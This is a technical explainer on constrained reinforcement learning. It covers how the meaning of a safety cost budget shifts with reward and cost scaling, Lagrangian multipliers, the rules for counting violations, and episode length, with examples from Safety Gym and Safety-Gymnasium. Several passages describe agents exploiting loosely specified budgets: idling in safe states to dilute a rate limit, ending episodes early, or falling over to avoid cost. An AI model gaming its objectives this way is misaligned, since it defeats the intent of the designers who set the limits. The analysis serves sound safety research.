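# How the meaning of a safety cost budget depends on episode length, discounting and the definition of cost

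## What a cost budget is and why rescaling the reward does not change it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, π, which may involve chance. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, and its length, T, is the number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

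Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number. Alongside the reward, the environment emits a step cost, c, which records unsafe behaviour and is often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a cost budget, a ceiling on the cost that may accumulate. The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In its episodic form the problem reads:

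maximise J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(T−1)] ≤ d

E is the average over episodes under the policy π, and d is the episodic budget. A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, so that later steps count for less. An algorithm can discount one and not the other. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) maximises a discounted return while limiting the undiscounted cost of an episode. To compare single actions, its algorithm uses a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action. The critic predicts discounted cost, so the paper first converts the budget to the same scale, as the section on discounting explains.

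### The running example: Safety Gym

The usual example is Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). In its simplest constrained task, a small robot drives across a flat arena towards a goal. It earns a little reward for getting closer and a bonus on arrival, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Circular hazards on the floor don't block the robot, but every step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1.

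Each episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all their constrained experiments. For these experiments, they combined all kinds of violation into a single cost of 0 or 1 per step, which is one of several ways to count violations. The robot can therefore be unsafe on an average of 25 steps per episode, a cost rate (cost per time step) of 0.025, or 2.5%.

Safety Gym supplies a cost for each step, but not the budget of 25. Ray and colleagues left the constraint function (which sum or average to limit) to the algorithm, and the threshold to the human designer. So the budget's meaning depends on choices that two parties make, possibly without consulting each other.

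Keeping cost close to this budget also greatly reduces return. The comparison used a standard algorithm called PPO that ignored cost as its baseline, and averaged results over the 18 constrained tasks, with three random seeds each. PPO with an adaptive penalty reduced the excess over the limit to 2.6% of the baseline's, but earned only 24% of the baseline's return.

### A limit compared with a penalty

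Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could use any ordinary algorithm to train the agent on r − wc, the reward minus a penalty with a fixed weight w. Ray and colleagues object that there is no invertible map from a safety specification to the right weight that can be checked before training. A designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps has to guess a weight, train the agent, count the unsafe steps and guess again. If the weight is too low, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing.

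Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that a single penalty weight transfers poorly from one robot to another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, once with fixed penalty weights and once with a weight that their algorithm adjusted during training. The table gives the average torque of the trained robots.

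| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 13.6% | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 26% |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 26.7% |
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 15.2% |

A weight of 0.1 did not usefully reduce the Swimmer's torque, but it cut the HalfCheetah's return from 2,989.5 to −0.4. With the largest weight, the Humanoid used more torque than it did with no penalty, presumably because training failed. The adjusted weight brought torque close to the 25% limit on five robots, though slightly over it on three of them. It kept the Ant's torque far below the limit, even though the Ant could have used more.

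The adjusted weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It comes from rewriting the constrained problem as a contest over one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The policy is adjusted to increase L, while λ is adjusted to decrease it. If cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L, so λ rises and violations carry a larger penalty. If cost is under budget, λ falls towards zero. Algorithms that alternate these two adjustments are called Lagrangian methods, and the designer sets d instead of w.

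Using the multiplier's final value as the weight of a fixed penalty does not always solve the constrained problem. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward that represents safety. In the right state, it earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least zero.

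Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves, the second reward averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, the constraint holds with slack and the main reward averages 0.2. The best feasible policy moves with probability 0.25, which brings the second reward to exactly zero and the main reward to 0.4. If the second reward is instead added to the main reward with a fixed weight λ, moving right from the left state is worth 1 − λ. The agent then always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1, and at exactly 1 every policy ties. So no fixed weight singles out the policy that moves a quarter of the time, as the budget does.

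### Why the scale of the reward drops out

Suppose we multiply every reward by the same constant a > 0, for example by switching from points to tenths of points. The expected return of every policy becomes aJ_r(π), because a constant factor comes out of sums and averages. The budget does not change, because it limits cost rather than reward.

The set of feasible policies is {π : J_c(π) ≤ d}. The reward does not occur in this definition, so the set stays as it was. Let π* be the best policy in it, so that J_r(π*) ≥ J_r(π) for every feasible π. Multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the inequality:

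aJ_r(π*) ≥ aJ_r(π) for every feasible π

So π* is still the best feasible policy. The same argument in reverse, dividing by a, shows that the rescaling creates no new optimum. The budget d needs no adjustment. The proof holds for discounted returns too, because they are also sums in which each reward appears once, multiplied by a fixed factor.

The multiplier does change. With rescaled rewards and a multiplier μ, the Lagrangian is

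aJ_r(π) − μ(J_c(π) − d) = a[J_r(π) − (μ/a)(J_c(π) − d)]

The square bracket is the old Lagrangian with μ/a in place of λ. If λ* was the optimal multiplier before, the new one satisfies μ/a = λ*, so μ = aλ*. The multiplier scales with the reward because its units are return per unit of cost. If allowing one more violation per episode would raise the best achievable return by about 0.4, then after a tenfold rescaling it would raise the return by about 4, but the budget would still be 25 violations.

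The effect of a fixed penalty does depend on the scale of the reward. If we multiply the reward by 10 and keep the penalty weight w the same, the agent trains on 10r − wc = 10(r − (w/10)c), which is the original problem with a tenth of the penalty. For this reason, Tessler and colleagues call constrained methods "reward agnostic" and say that penalties added by hand are not.

The proof holds only if every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. Safety Gym's reward consists of a small term for progress and a large bonus for reaching the goal, so doubling only the bonus changes the task. Clipping large rewards to a maximum also changes it. Both changes leave the feasible set the same, but they may change which policy in it is best.

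### Changes that do move the budget or the best policy

Rescaling the cost, unlike rescaling the reward, changes what the budget means. If we multiply every step cost by b > 0, we must also multiply the budget d by b to allow the same set of policies. For example, suppose a Safety Gym task has a budget of 25, and the cost of each unsafe step rises from 1 to 10. The robot may then be unsafe for an average of 2.5 steps per episode instead of 25. Keeping the original limit requires a budget of 250.

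Adding a constant is easier to get wrong. Suppose a designer adds k to every step cost, perhaps to penalize running the robot at all. This raises the total over an episode of T steps by kT, so the budget must rise from d to d + kT to keep the same policies feasible. With k = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the budget of 25 becomes 125.

This works only because every Safety Gym episode has the same length. If episodes can end early, for instance on reaching a goal, the added amount becomes k times the expected length, which depends on the policy. A policy that finishes in 400 steps with 60 violations far exceeds the original budget of 25, but its shifted cost is 60 + 40 = 100, which is within the shifted budget of 125. A policy that runs for the full 1,000 steps with 26 violations has a shifted cost of 26 + 100 = 126 and fails. No single replacement budget works for all policies, because the shifted cost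 mixes violations with time.

Adding a constant m to every reward leaves the feasible set unchanged but raises each policy's expected return by m times its expected episode length. If T is fixed, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If T varies, policies with longer episodes gain more, so the ranking can change. Tessler and colleagues use a grid world where this would matter. A rover crosses rocky ground to a goal, receives a small negative reward per step, and ends the episode if it hits a rock. The constraint limits the probability of a crash, and shorter paths pass more rocks.

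In an invented example, reaching the goal is worth 1, each step subtracts 0.01 from the rover's reward, and two paths, one of 10 steps and one of 20, both satisfy the crash limit. If we ignore the rare crashes, the short path returns 0.9 and the long one 0.8. Adding 0.02 to every step's reward changes the totals to 1.1 and 1.2, so the long path now has the higher return, although the crash limit still means the same thing. A rover that circles in a safe corner for as long as the episode allows may score higher than both.

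### The learning algorithm still depends on reward scale

All of this concerns the problem and its exact solution. A learning algorithm has to find that solution by small steps, and here the scale of the reward comes back. The usual rule for the multiplier, in the notation of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, is

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + K_I(J_c − d))

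where K_I is a step size. The reward is absent from this rule, so λ moves at a speed that depends on cost alone, towards a target that scales with the reward. Say K_I is 0.001 and the agent runs 10 over budget. Each update then adds 0.01. A target of 0.5 is 50 updates away. Multiply the rewards by 10 and the target becomes 5, which takes 500 updates at the same excess, with the agent over budget all the while. Shrink the rewards instead and λ shoots past its target, so the agent becomes too cautious.

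Stooke and colleagues treat this rule as a controller that reacts to the accumulated error. They add a term for the current error and a term for its rate of increase, which makes it a PID controller. Both terms damp the swings of cost around the limit, but they each add a step size to set. If rewards are multiplied by ρ, the initial multiplier and all three step sizes must also be multiplied by ρ to reproduce the same learning curve.

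*CSPO* (2026) reports that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier often became overly conservative when the multiplier started high, and could violate the constraint for long stretches or oscillate when it started low. This finding favours the rival method that the paper proposes, but the arithmetic above also predicts it.

A cap on the multiplier can also cause problems when the reward is rescaled. Tessler and colleagues keep λ between 0 and a maximum. If the optimal multiplier is 4, a cap of 5 is high enough, but multiplying the reward by ten raises the optimum to 40, and with the cap still at 5 the algorithm can no longer penalize violations enough. Suitable caps also differ between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that adapt from a record of earlier episodes, sets the cap by trying fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and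 taking the largest up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns without a penalty. The resulting cap was 1 in a small grid world called DarkRoom, 10 in two tasks and 30 in two others. Because the test compares returns with each other, the cap scales with the reward, at least to the nearest value tried. The multiplier's step size equals the cap, so it scales too.

Stooke and colleagues offer a more direct remedy. A policy improves by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change of its parameters raises the objective fastest. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

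β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

At λ = 1, reward and cost then influence the policy equally, whatever their units. If rewards grow tenfold, so does β, and the balance between reward and cost at any given λ stays the same. The multiplier no longer has to be adjusted for the reward scale, and the correction also helps when the sizes of the two gradients diverge during a run.

They tested this on the robot-and-hazards task with a cost limit of 25 and with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the correction, the three runs differed greatly, and at the largest scale λ had not reached its full value by the end of training. With it, the learning curves nearly coincided. They report similar results in other Safety Gym environments. One weakness of the formula is that when violations become rare, the cost gradient may be mostly sampling noise, which β scales up to the length of the reward gradient.

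Another option is to normalise rewards and costs separately, which Stooke and colleagues mention but did not try. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in a method that scores each attempt against a group of others. It divides the reward and each cost by their own spread within the group before weighting them, so a constant factor on the reward cancels exactly. If the method added them up first and normalised the sum, changing one multiplier would also alter the effective weight of the other terms.

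Rescaling the cost affects a Lagrangian method more than rescaling the reward does. Multiplying both the costs and the budget by 10 leaves the constraint unchanged, but it divides the optimal multiplier by 10 and makes each update of λ ten times larger, so λ moves a hundred times faster relative to its optimal value. The gradient ratio β removes one of these factors of ten because it keeps the optimal multiplier unchanged. Dividing the excess J_c − d by d before the update removes the other, provided that the budget isn't zero.

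## How violations are counted

If every step cost doubles, doubling the budget restores the original limit. A change to the rule for counting violations is harder to offset. The rule determines whether a cost records only that a violation occurred or also how bad it was, and whether two violations at the same moment count once or twice. It also determines whether ten steps inside a hazard count as ten violations or one incident, and whether each kind of violation has its own budget or shares one with the others.

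### One episode under five rules

In a hypothetical episode of a Safety Gym task with hazards and vases (small blocks that represent fragile objects), the robot enters hazards three times, staying for 10 steps, 4 steps and 1 step. It also touches a vase during 4 steps of the first visit. The environment records hazard and vase violations separately, as two cost channels.

Let z_t be 1 if the robot is inside a hazard at step t and 0 otherwise, and let v_t do the same for touching a vase. Let u_t be 1 if either of them is 1. Three of the counts are then sums over the episode:

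unsafe steps: N = Σ u_t = 10 + 4 + 1 = 15

summed channel costs: S = Σ (z_t + v_t) = 15 + 4 = 19

incidents: I = Σ u_t(1 − u_(t−1)) = 3

The product in the last line is 1 only when an unsafe step follows a safe one, so it marks the start of each incident. Setting u_(−1) to 0 allows an episode to begin with an incident. The vase contact happens during the first hazard visit, so it doesn't add another incident. Violations can also be counted by the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which is 10 here, or by the number of unsafe episodes, which is 1.

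A budget usually limits the average cost over episodes, so suppose every episode is like this one. The table shows which counts stay within a budget of 5 and which within a budget of 16.

| Rule | Count | Budget of 5 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with any violation | 15 | exceeded | met |
| Sum over channels | 19 | exceeded | exceeded |
| Hazard entries | 3 | met | met |
| Longest unbroken run | 10 | exceeded | met |
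| Unsafe episodes | 1 | met | met |

The same behaviour passes or fails depending on the counting rule. At a budget of 16, only the sum over channels fails, because it counts four steps twice. In the last row, neither budget limits anything, since an episode can add at most 1. A useful budget there would be a fraction, such as 0.05, which allows one unsafe episode in 20.

### Whether a violation happened, or how bad it was

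By default, Safety Gym uses an indicator cost, which is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so a budget is easy to read as a number of unsafe steps. But a robot that clips the edge of a hazard gets the same cost per step as one that drives through the middle.

An indicator cost records that an agent broke a limit, but not by how much. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, adds tasks in which simulated animals and humanoids run as fast as they can under a speed limit. The cost is 1 on each step above the limit. When trained with PPO and no constraint, the four-legged Ant had an average cost of 944 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. It was speeding nearly all the time, but the cost would be the same whether it was slightly over the limit or at twice the limit.

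A magnitude cost records the size of the violation instead. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second and the cost is the excess speed. With a budget of 25, a robot moving at 2.1 can speed for 250 steps, and one moving at 4 can speed for 12.5. If the cost is the square of the excess, the same budget allows 2,500 steps at 2.1 and 6.25 at 4. With an indicator cost, it allows 25 steps at either speed. So a designer who wants to measure severity also has to decide how fast harm grows with the size of the violation, and that decision changes how much speeding the budget allows.

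A benchmark's description doesn't always make clear which kind of cost the benchmark uses. In their main text, Ji and colleagues describe the speed cost as the length of the velocity vector. Taken literally, this would give a robot moving at a legal 1 metre per second a cost of 1 on every step. Their appendix gives the indicator instead, as does Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page.

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation defines the cost of a hazard as a constant multiplied by the difference between the hazard's radius and the robot's distance from its centre. The cost is therefore close to zero at the edge and largest at the centre. If the radius is 0.2 and the constant is 1, a robot that stays at the centre adds 0.2 per step and reaches a budget of 25 in 125 steps. A robot that stays halfway to the centre adds 0.1 per step and takes 250 steps. With an indicator cost, which adds 1 for each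 step inside the hazard, either robot would reach the budget in 25 steps.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the costs in these navigation tasks as binary. The graded and binary descriptions are both correct if the software first computes a graded value and then replaces anything above zero with 1. A user can check by printing the cost at each step while the robot drives into a hazard. The cost will stay at 1 if it is binary and rise towards the hazard's centre if it is graded.

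This choice can also be a setting in the training software. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has a version of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks for agents that learn a model of their environment. In that version, a function computes costs from the robot's observations, and its "is_binary" setting is on by default. Switching it off would change the units of the cost but not the task's name or budget.

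Some designers may be unable to write down a cost. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, argue that cost functions and budgets are hard to specify because the designer would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. They instead learn the definition of safety from a small number of labels, using a model that estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome.

### Several kinds of violation at once

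Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object at every step, along with an aggregate. The aggregate can be the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that is 1 if any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the indicator as the single cost in their experiments.

Safety-Gymnasium reuses many of these tasks, and its users commonly keep the budget of 25. Its step function returns a single cost, which the sample program on its *Basic Usage* page adds up over the episode. According to Tetteh and Fleming, this cost is the sum of the task's active binary channels in the navigation tasks. If so, touching a vase inside a hazard gives a cost of 2 in Safety-Gymnasium, compared with 1 in Ray and colleagues' experiments.

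The evidence that costs are summed across objects is Tetteh and Fleming's description. Ji and colleagues describe the cost of each object separately, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists the channels at each difficulty level without a rule for combining them. Another of the benchmark's tasks, Safety Finger, does not sum costs. A robotic hand must keep three finger joints within set ranges, and the cost is 1 whether one joint is out of range or all three are. A user could settle the question for navigation by looking for a step with a cost of 2.

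How much the choice between the sum and the indicator matters depends on the task. Level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase, but only the hazards carry a cost. With only one cost channel, the sum and the indicator are equal, so a budget of 25 means the same thing under both. Pushing the vase adds no cost under either rule, even if the robot does it for the whole episode.

Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases now carry costs too, which the code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* page turns on with one setting. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page, which covers movable objects, lists two vase costs that are on by default at this level, one for contact and one for velocity. With the hazard cost, that makes three channels. In the episode above, if the vase also moved fast enough to trigger the velocity cost on all 4 contact steps, the sum would be 23 instead of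 19, but the number of unsafe steps would still be 15.

For a task with m binary channels, the two counts always satisfy

N ≤ S ≤ mN

because each unsafe step adds at least 1 and at most m to the sum. The inequality also holds for averages over episodes. At level 2, a summed budget of 25 therefore allows anything from 25 unsafe steps, if the violations never overlap, down to about 8, if the robot is always pushing a vase inside a hazard. With the indicator, 25 always means 25 steps. The sum is at least as strict, and how much stricter depends on how the robot drives.

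This makes results from the two benchmarks hard to compare even when both give d = 25. Suppose a policy averages 20 unsafe steps and touches a vase inside a hazard on 8 of them. Ignoring the velocity cost, its cost is 20 with the indicator, which meets the budget, and 28 with the sum, which exceeds it. Comparisons within Safety-Gymnasium have a similar problem. Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO agent, with the simplest robot, had an average cost of 48 at level 1 and 159 at level 2. Level 2 has more to bump into, but if the channels are summed, part of the increase comes from counting some steps more than once, and the totals alone do not show how much.

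Users can also change an object's cost formula or the number of objects, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page. Two papers that name the same task may therefore have measured different costs, and readers can't tell unless the papers report any changes.

### One shared budget or one per channel

A constrained Markov decision process can have several costs, each with its own limit:

J_c1(π) ≤ d_1, J_c2(π) ≤ d_2, …, J_ck(π) ≤ d_k

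A shared budget lets the agent trade one kind of violation for another. If the budget is 25 steps summed over hazards and vases, the agent can spend all 25 in hazards or all 25 touching vases, and it will choose whichever earns more reward. That is reasonable if the two violations are equally bad. But if the hazard stands for a wet floor and the vase for a person, the agent can use the whole budget on contact with the person.

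Separate budgets prevent this. In the example episode, the hazard count is 15 and the vase count is 4. If each channel has a budget of 16, the episode passes. If each has a budget of 5, the episode fails on hazards and passes on vases. Dividing a total budget of 16 between the channels can't make the episode pass, because the counts add up to 19, but the division affects which channel fails. With 12 for hazards and 4 for vases, the episode fails on hazards. With 15 for hazards and 1 for vases, it fails on vases.

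A policy that meets separate budgets also meets a shared budget equal to their sum, but the reverse may not hold. Keeping hazards to 20 and vases to 5 keeps their sum to 25, but a policy with a sum of 25 may have 25 vase contacts. The disadvantage of separate budgets is that the designer has to choose a number for every channel, and a Lagrangian method has to adjust a multiplier for each.

Weighting the channels in a shared budget is a compromise. If a vase contact counts as 5 and a hazard step as 1, the example episode has a total cost of 15 + 20 = 35. The agent can still trade one vase contact for five hazard steps without changing the total. An unweighted sum also allows such trades, at a one-to-one rate that the designer may not have chosen deliberately.

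### Steps, incidents and runs

Counting unsafe steps measures harm by how long contact lasts. This works for something like radiation, where each extra second adds to the dose, but it works badly for collisions. A robot that hits a vase at full speed and bounces off after 2 steps has a cost of 2, while one that leans gently against it for 10 steps has a cost of 10, so a tight budget favors the crash. It also favors crossing hazards quickly, because a robot moving twice as fast spends half as many steps inside. The count also depends on how many steps the simulator takes per second (see the section on episode length).

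Counting incidents has the opposite problem. A robot that enters one hazard and stays there for 600 steps has a count of 1, while the robot in the example has a count of 3 from only 15 unsafe steps. Once inside a hazard, a robot can't lower its count by leaving, and it adds another incident if it has to come back in.

An incident count also needs a rule for when an incident is over. Suppose the robot drives along the edge of a hazard and is inside it on every second step for 20 steps. The formula above gives 10 incidents. If the designer requires five safe steps in a row before a new incident can begin, the count is 1. This behaviour therefore exceeds a budget of 5 under the first rule but not under the second.

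Safety-Gymnasium has another timing rule for tasks in which the robot must press the right button. According to its documentation, pressing a wrong button has a cost only when a timer has reached zero. The timer starts at 10 and falls by 1 per step. Describing a cost of 25 as "25 wrong-button steps" therefore leaves out wrong presses made during the countdown.

Counting incidents also requires memory, which a simple step cost doesn't have. To recognise a new entry into an unsafe state, the software must check whether the previous step was unsafe. The agent and its cost critic need this information as input too, since otherwise the same position could have a cost of 1 at one time and 0 at another with no difference they could observe. The *Cost Function* page in the documentation of MASA, another safe reinforcement learning library, describes a cost function that depends only on labels for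 the current state, such as "in a hazard", and a separate constraint object that may keep counters from one step to the next.

Tracking the longest run takes more memory, but its length can still be written as a sum of step costs. The software stores the length of the current run and of the longest run so far, and assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the current run exceeds the previous longest. In the example, each of the 10 steps in the first visit adds 1. The later visits last 4 steps and 1 step, so they add nothing and the total is 10. An ordinary algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning could then limit the longest run if the agent observes both lengths.

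In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker proposed a metric based on this count, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). EMCC is the longest run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. They introduced it to assess safety during training, because two agents with the same total cost may have accumulated it in very different ways.

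Suppose one policy touches a hazard 20 times per episode, for one step each time, and another enters a hazard once and takes 20 steps to get out. Both have a total cost of 20 and meet a budget of 25, but the EMCC is 1 for the first and 20 for the second. The total cost doesn't show this difference, which is important if danger builds up with exposure or if a long run of violations means that the robot is stuck.

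Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in one of their measures, the average cost per step over all of training. A training run whose cost swings widely can have the same average as a steady one, although they consider the steady one clearly better.

EMCC doesn't measure how often violations recur. If a robot repeatedly spends 2 steps in a hazard and then one step outside, its longest run is 2, even if it does this 100 times and is unsafe on 200 steps. Because EMCC counts only steps, it also treats a hard collision the same as a light touch of equal length. It is most useful when reported with the total cost. A high total with a low EMCC points to many short violations, while similar values for both point to one long violation.

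### Why no fixed factor converts one count into another

Ray and colleagues think of the threshold as the point beyond which lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. A designer who has found this point by counting unsafe steps can't multiply it by a fixed factor to get the threshold for another count, because the ratio between the two counts varies from policy to policy.

Suppose a task with hazards and vases has an indicator budget of 25 unsafe steps. Policy A spends 26 steps per episode in hazards and never touches a vase. Policy B spends 20 steps in hazards and touches a vase on each of those steps. If contact is the only vase cost, the numbers are as follows:

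| Policy | Unsafe steps | Summed channel costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 2 |

Policy A violates the indicator budget and policy B satisfies it. A summed budget must be at least 40 for B to satisfy it, but then A satisfies it too. So no summed budget, whatever factor was used to set it, allows the same policies as the indicator budget.

Counting incidents instead of steps can reverse which of two policies has the higher cost. Suppose one policy enters a hazard once and stays for 26 steps, while another enters 20 times for one step each. A budget of 25 steps rejects the first and accepts the second. No incident budget can do the same, because it would have to reject a count of 1 and accept a count of 20.

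A budget on one count can still guarantee a limit on the other. Because N ≤ S, a summed budget of 25 also keeps unsafe steps to 25 on average. On a task with three channels, an indicator budget of 25/3, or about 8.3, keeps the average sum to 25. Such budgets are safe but may be much too strict, because they are set for the worst possible overlap. An exact conversion requires a constant ratio between the counts. For example, if every violation lasts exactly one step and no two coincide, then unsafe steps, incidents and summed costs are all equal.

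A ratio measured on a trained agent is not a reliable way to convert a budget, because the agent's behaviour changes when it trains under the new rule. In the example episode the ratio is 19/15, or about 1.27, which would turn an indicator budget of 25 into a summed budget of about 31.7. Under the summed rule, touching a vase inside a hazard incurs twice the cost of being in the hazard alone, so the agent has an incentive to give up vase contacts first. If it avoids them completely, the ratio falls to 1, and the summed budget allows about 31.7 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25.

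## How episode length changes the budget

After choosing a counting rule, a designer still has to check how many steps the budget covers. If an agent spends its whole episodic budget d over an episode of fixed length T, then

cost rate = d/T

Safety Gym's budget of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. If the budget stays at 25, cutting the episode to 250 steps raises the allowed rate to 10%, and extending it to 4,000 steps lowers the rate to 0.625%.

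Splitting a job into episodes has the same effect. Suppose a robot works for 4,000 steps, with d = 25 for each episode. As a single episode, the job allows an average of 25 unsafe steps. As four episodes of 1,000 steps it allows 100, and as sixteen episodes of 250 steps it allows 400.

### Total, rate or probability

A designer who changes T has to decide what should stay the same. Leaving d alone preserves the total. Scaling d in proportion to T preserves the rate. The designer may instead care about the chance of any violation at all. If each step has an independent probability p of a violation, that chance is

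P(any violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

because (1 − p)^T is the chance that all T steps are safe. To keep it constant, p must fall as T grows.

The table shows the budget and cost rate that each choice requires. The last row sets the chance of any violation at 5%, because a budget of 25 is far too loose to keep that chance low. At a cost rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one violation is already 99.8% after 250 steps.

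| What stays the same | T = 250 | T = 1,000 | T = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 25 | d = 25, rate 10% | d = 25, rate 2.5% | d = 25, rate 0.625% |
| Rate of 2.5% | d = 6.25, rate 2.5% | d = 25, rate 2.5% | d = 100, rate 2.5% |
| 5% chance of any violation | d = 0.0513, rate 0.0205% | d = 0.0513, rate 0.00513% | d = 0.0513, rate 0.00128% |

In the last row, d is the expected number of violations, pT. It hardly changes with T because, for small p, the chance of any violation is about 1 − e^(−pT), which depends only on pT. Preserving a small chance of violation is therefore almost the same as preserving a total, but the total has to be about 0.05 instead of 25. If the rate is preserved, the chance of violation varies greatly with episode length, and a per-step probability that gives a 5% chance over 1,000 steps gives 1.3% over 250 steps and 18.5% over 4,000.

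Independence is a strong assumption, since a robot inside a hazard will probably still be there on the next step. Even without independence, the chance of any violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, because every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. A budget of 0.05 therefore keeps that chance at or below 5% at any episode length.

A fixed total suits wear and other costs that use up a finite stock. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The battery's capacity is the same however long the route is. A fixed total per episode also suits a gearbox that can withstand a certain number of overloads, if a mechanic services it after every episode. If the gearbox is serviced only after every tenth episode, the total has to cover all ten episodes.

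A fixed rate suits exposure, such as time spent in noise or fumes, if the limit applies to a set period like a working day, so that two days allow twice as much. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) starts from a rate limit, d_rate, which allows d_rate × N violations in an episode of N steps. It sets d_rate to 0.1, so an episode of 1,000 steps could contain 100 violations, four times Safety Gym's usual budget.

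For a catastrophe, such as a crash that destroys the robot, it makes sense to keep the probability over the whole job fixed. With a constant rate, that probability would increase each time the job was extended, as in the rise from 5% to 18.5%.

These choices assume that an episode is a meaningful unit. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) argues that it often is. Its constraint concerns reward, but the same reasoning applies to cost. If an episode is a robot's walk from a starting point to an end point, a guarantee for every episode can mean that the robot suffers no damage while learning to walk. A limit that spans many episodes can't provide that guarantee. The argument is much weaker if the simulator's author set the episode length to 1,000 steps for convenience.

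### Episodes of different lengths

Many tasks have a maximum length instead of a fixed one. In Tetteh and Fleming's formulation, an episode ends when the environment terminates it or when it reaches 1,000 steps, and the budget of 25 applies to the total cost in either case.

Suppose policy A finishes a task in 100 steps, 5 of them unsafe, while policy B takes 1,000 steps, 20 of them unsafe. Their cost rates are 5% and 2%. Only A stays within a total budget of 10 unsafe steps, but only B stays within a rate limit of 2.5%.

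The right verdict depends on what happens after the episode. If the task is to deliver one parcel and then stop, A does less harm. If the robot starts a new delivery whenever it finishes one, then over 1,000 steps A is unsafe 50 times and B 20 times, but A delivers ten parcels and B delivers one. A designer has to decide whether harm per parcel or harm per step matters more.

When episode lengths vary, "the cost rate" is ambiguous too. Ray and colleagues pool all the steps of a training run, and say that the average episode met the constraint if the pooled rate times the average episode length is at most d. Pooling gives long episodes more weight. If half of a policy's episodes look like A's and half like B's, its pooled rate is 25/1,100, or about 2.3%, which meets a limit of 2.5%. But the average of the episodes' own rates is 3.5%, which exceeds that limit.

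A pooled rate limit q fits the standard constrained problem, because E[C] ≤ qE[T], where C is the total cost of an episode, is the same condition as

E[Σ (c_t − q)] ≤ 0

The designer subtracts q from every step cost and sets the budget to zero. With q = 0.025, an unsafe step has a cost of 0.975 and a safe step has a cost of −0.025, so 39 safe steps offset one unsafe step.

The agent can therefore meet a rate limit by spending extra steps in safe states. If policy A waits in a safe corner for 100 steps before finishing, its rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, though it is still unsafe 5 times. Ray and colleagues use the rate to compare training runs of very unequal length, and they mention that a much longer run can similarly "average away" bad behaviour early in training.

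A total budget creates the opposite incentive, to end early. Under a Lagrangian method with multiplier λ, the agent gains from ending an episode whenever the reward it still expects is less than λ times the cost it still expects. With λ = 0.4, a robot that expects 3 more points of reward and 10 more violations would lose 1 point by continuing. The designer may want the robot to stop, if it parks and waits for help. But if falling over also ends the episode and has no cost, the robot may learn to fall over.

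Imposing both a total budget and a rate limit closes some of these loopholes. So does giving an unwanted ending its own cost, or leaving idle steps out of the rate calculation.

### How an episode ends

A fixed time limit is the simplest case, because episode length doesn't depend on behaviour and d/T keeps its meaning. The cut-off can still leave some harm uncounted. A robot that enters a hazard 10 steps before the limit adds 10 to the total cost, even if it would have needed 30 steps to get out.

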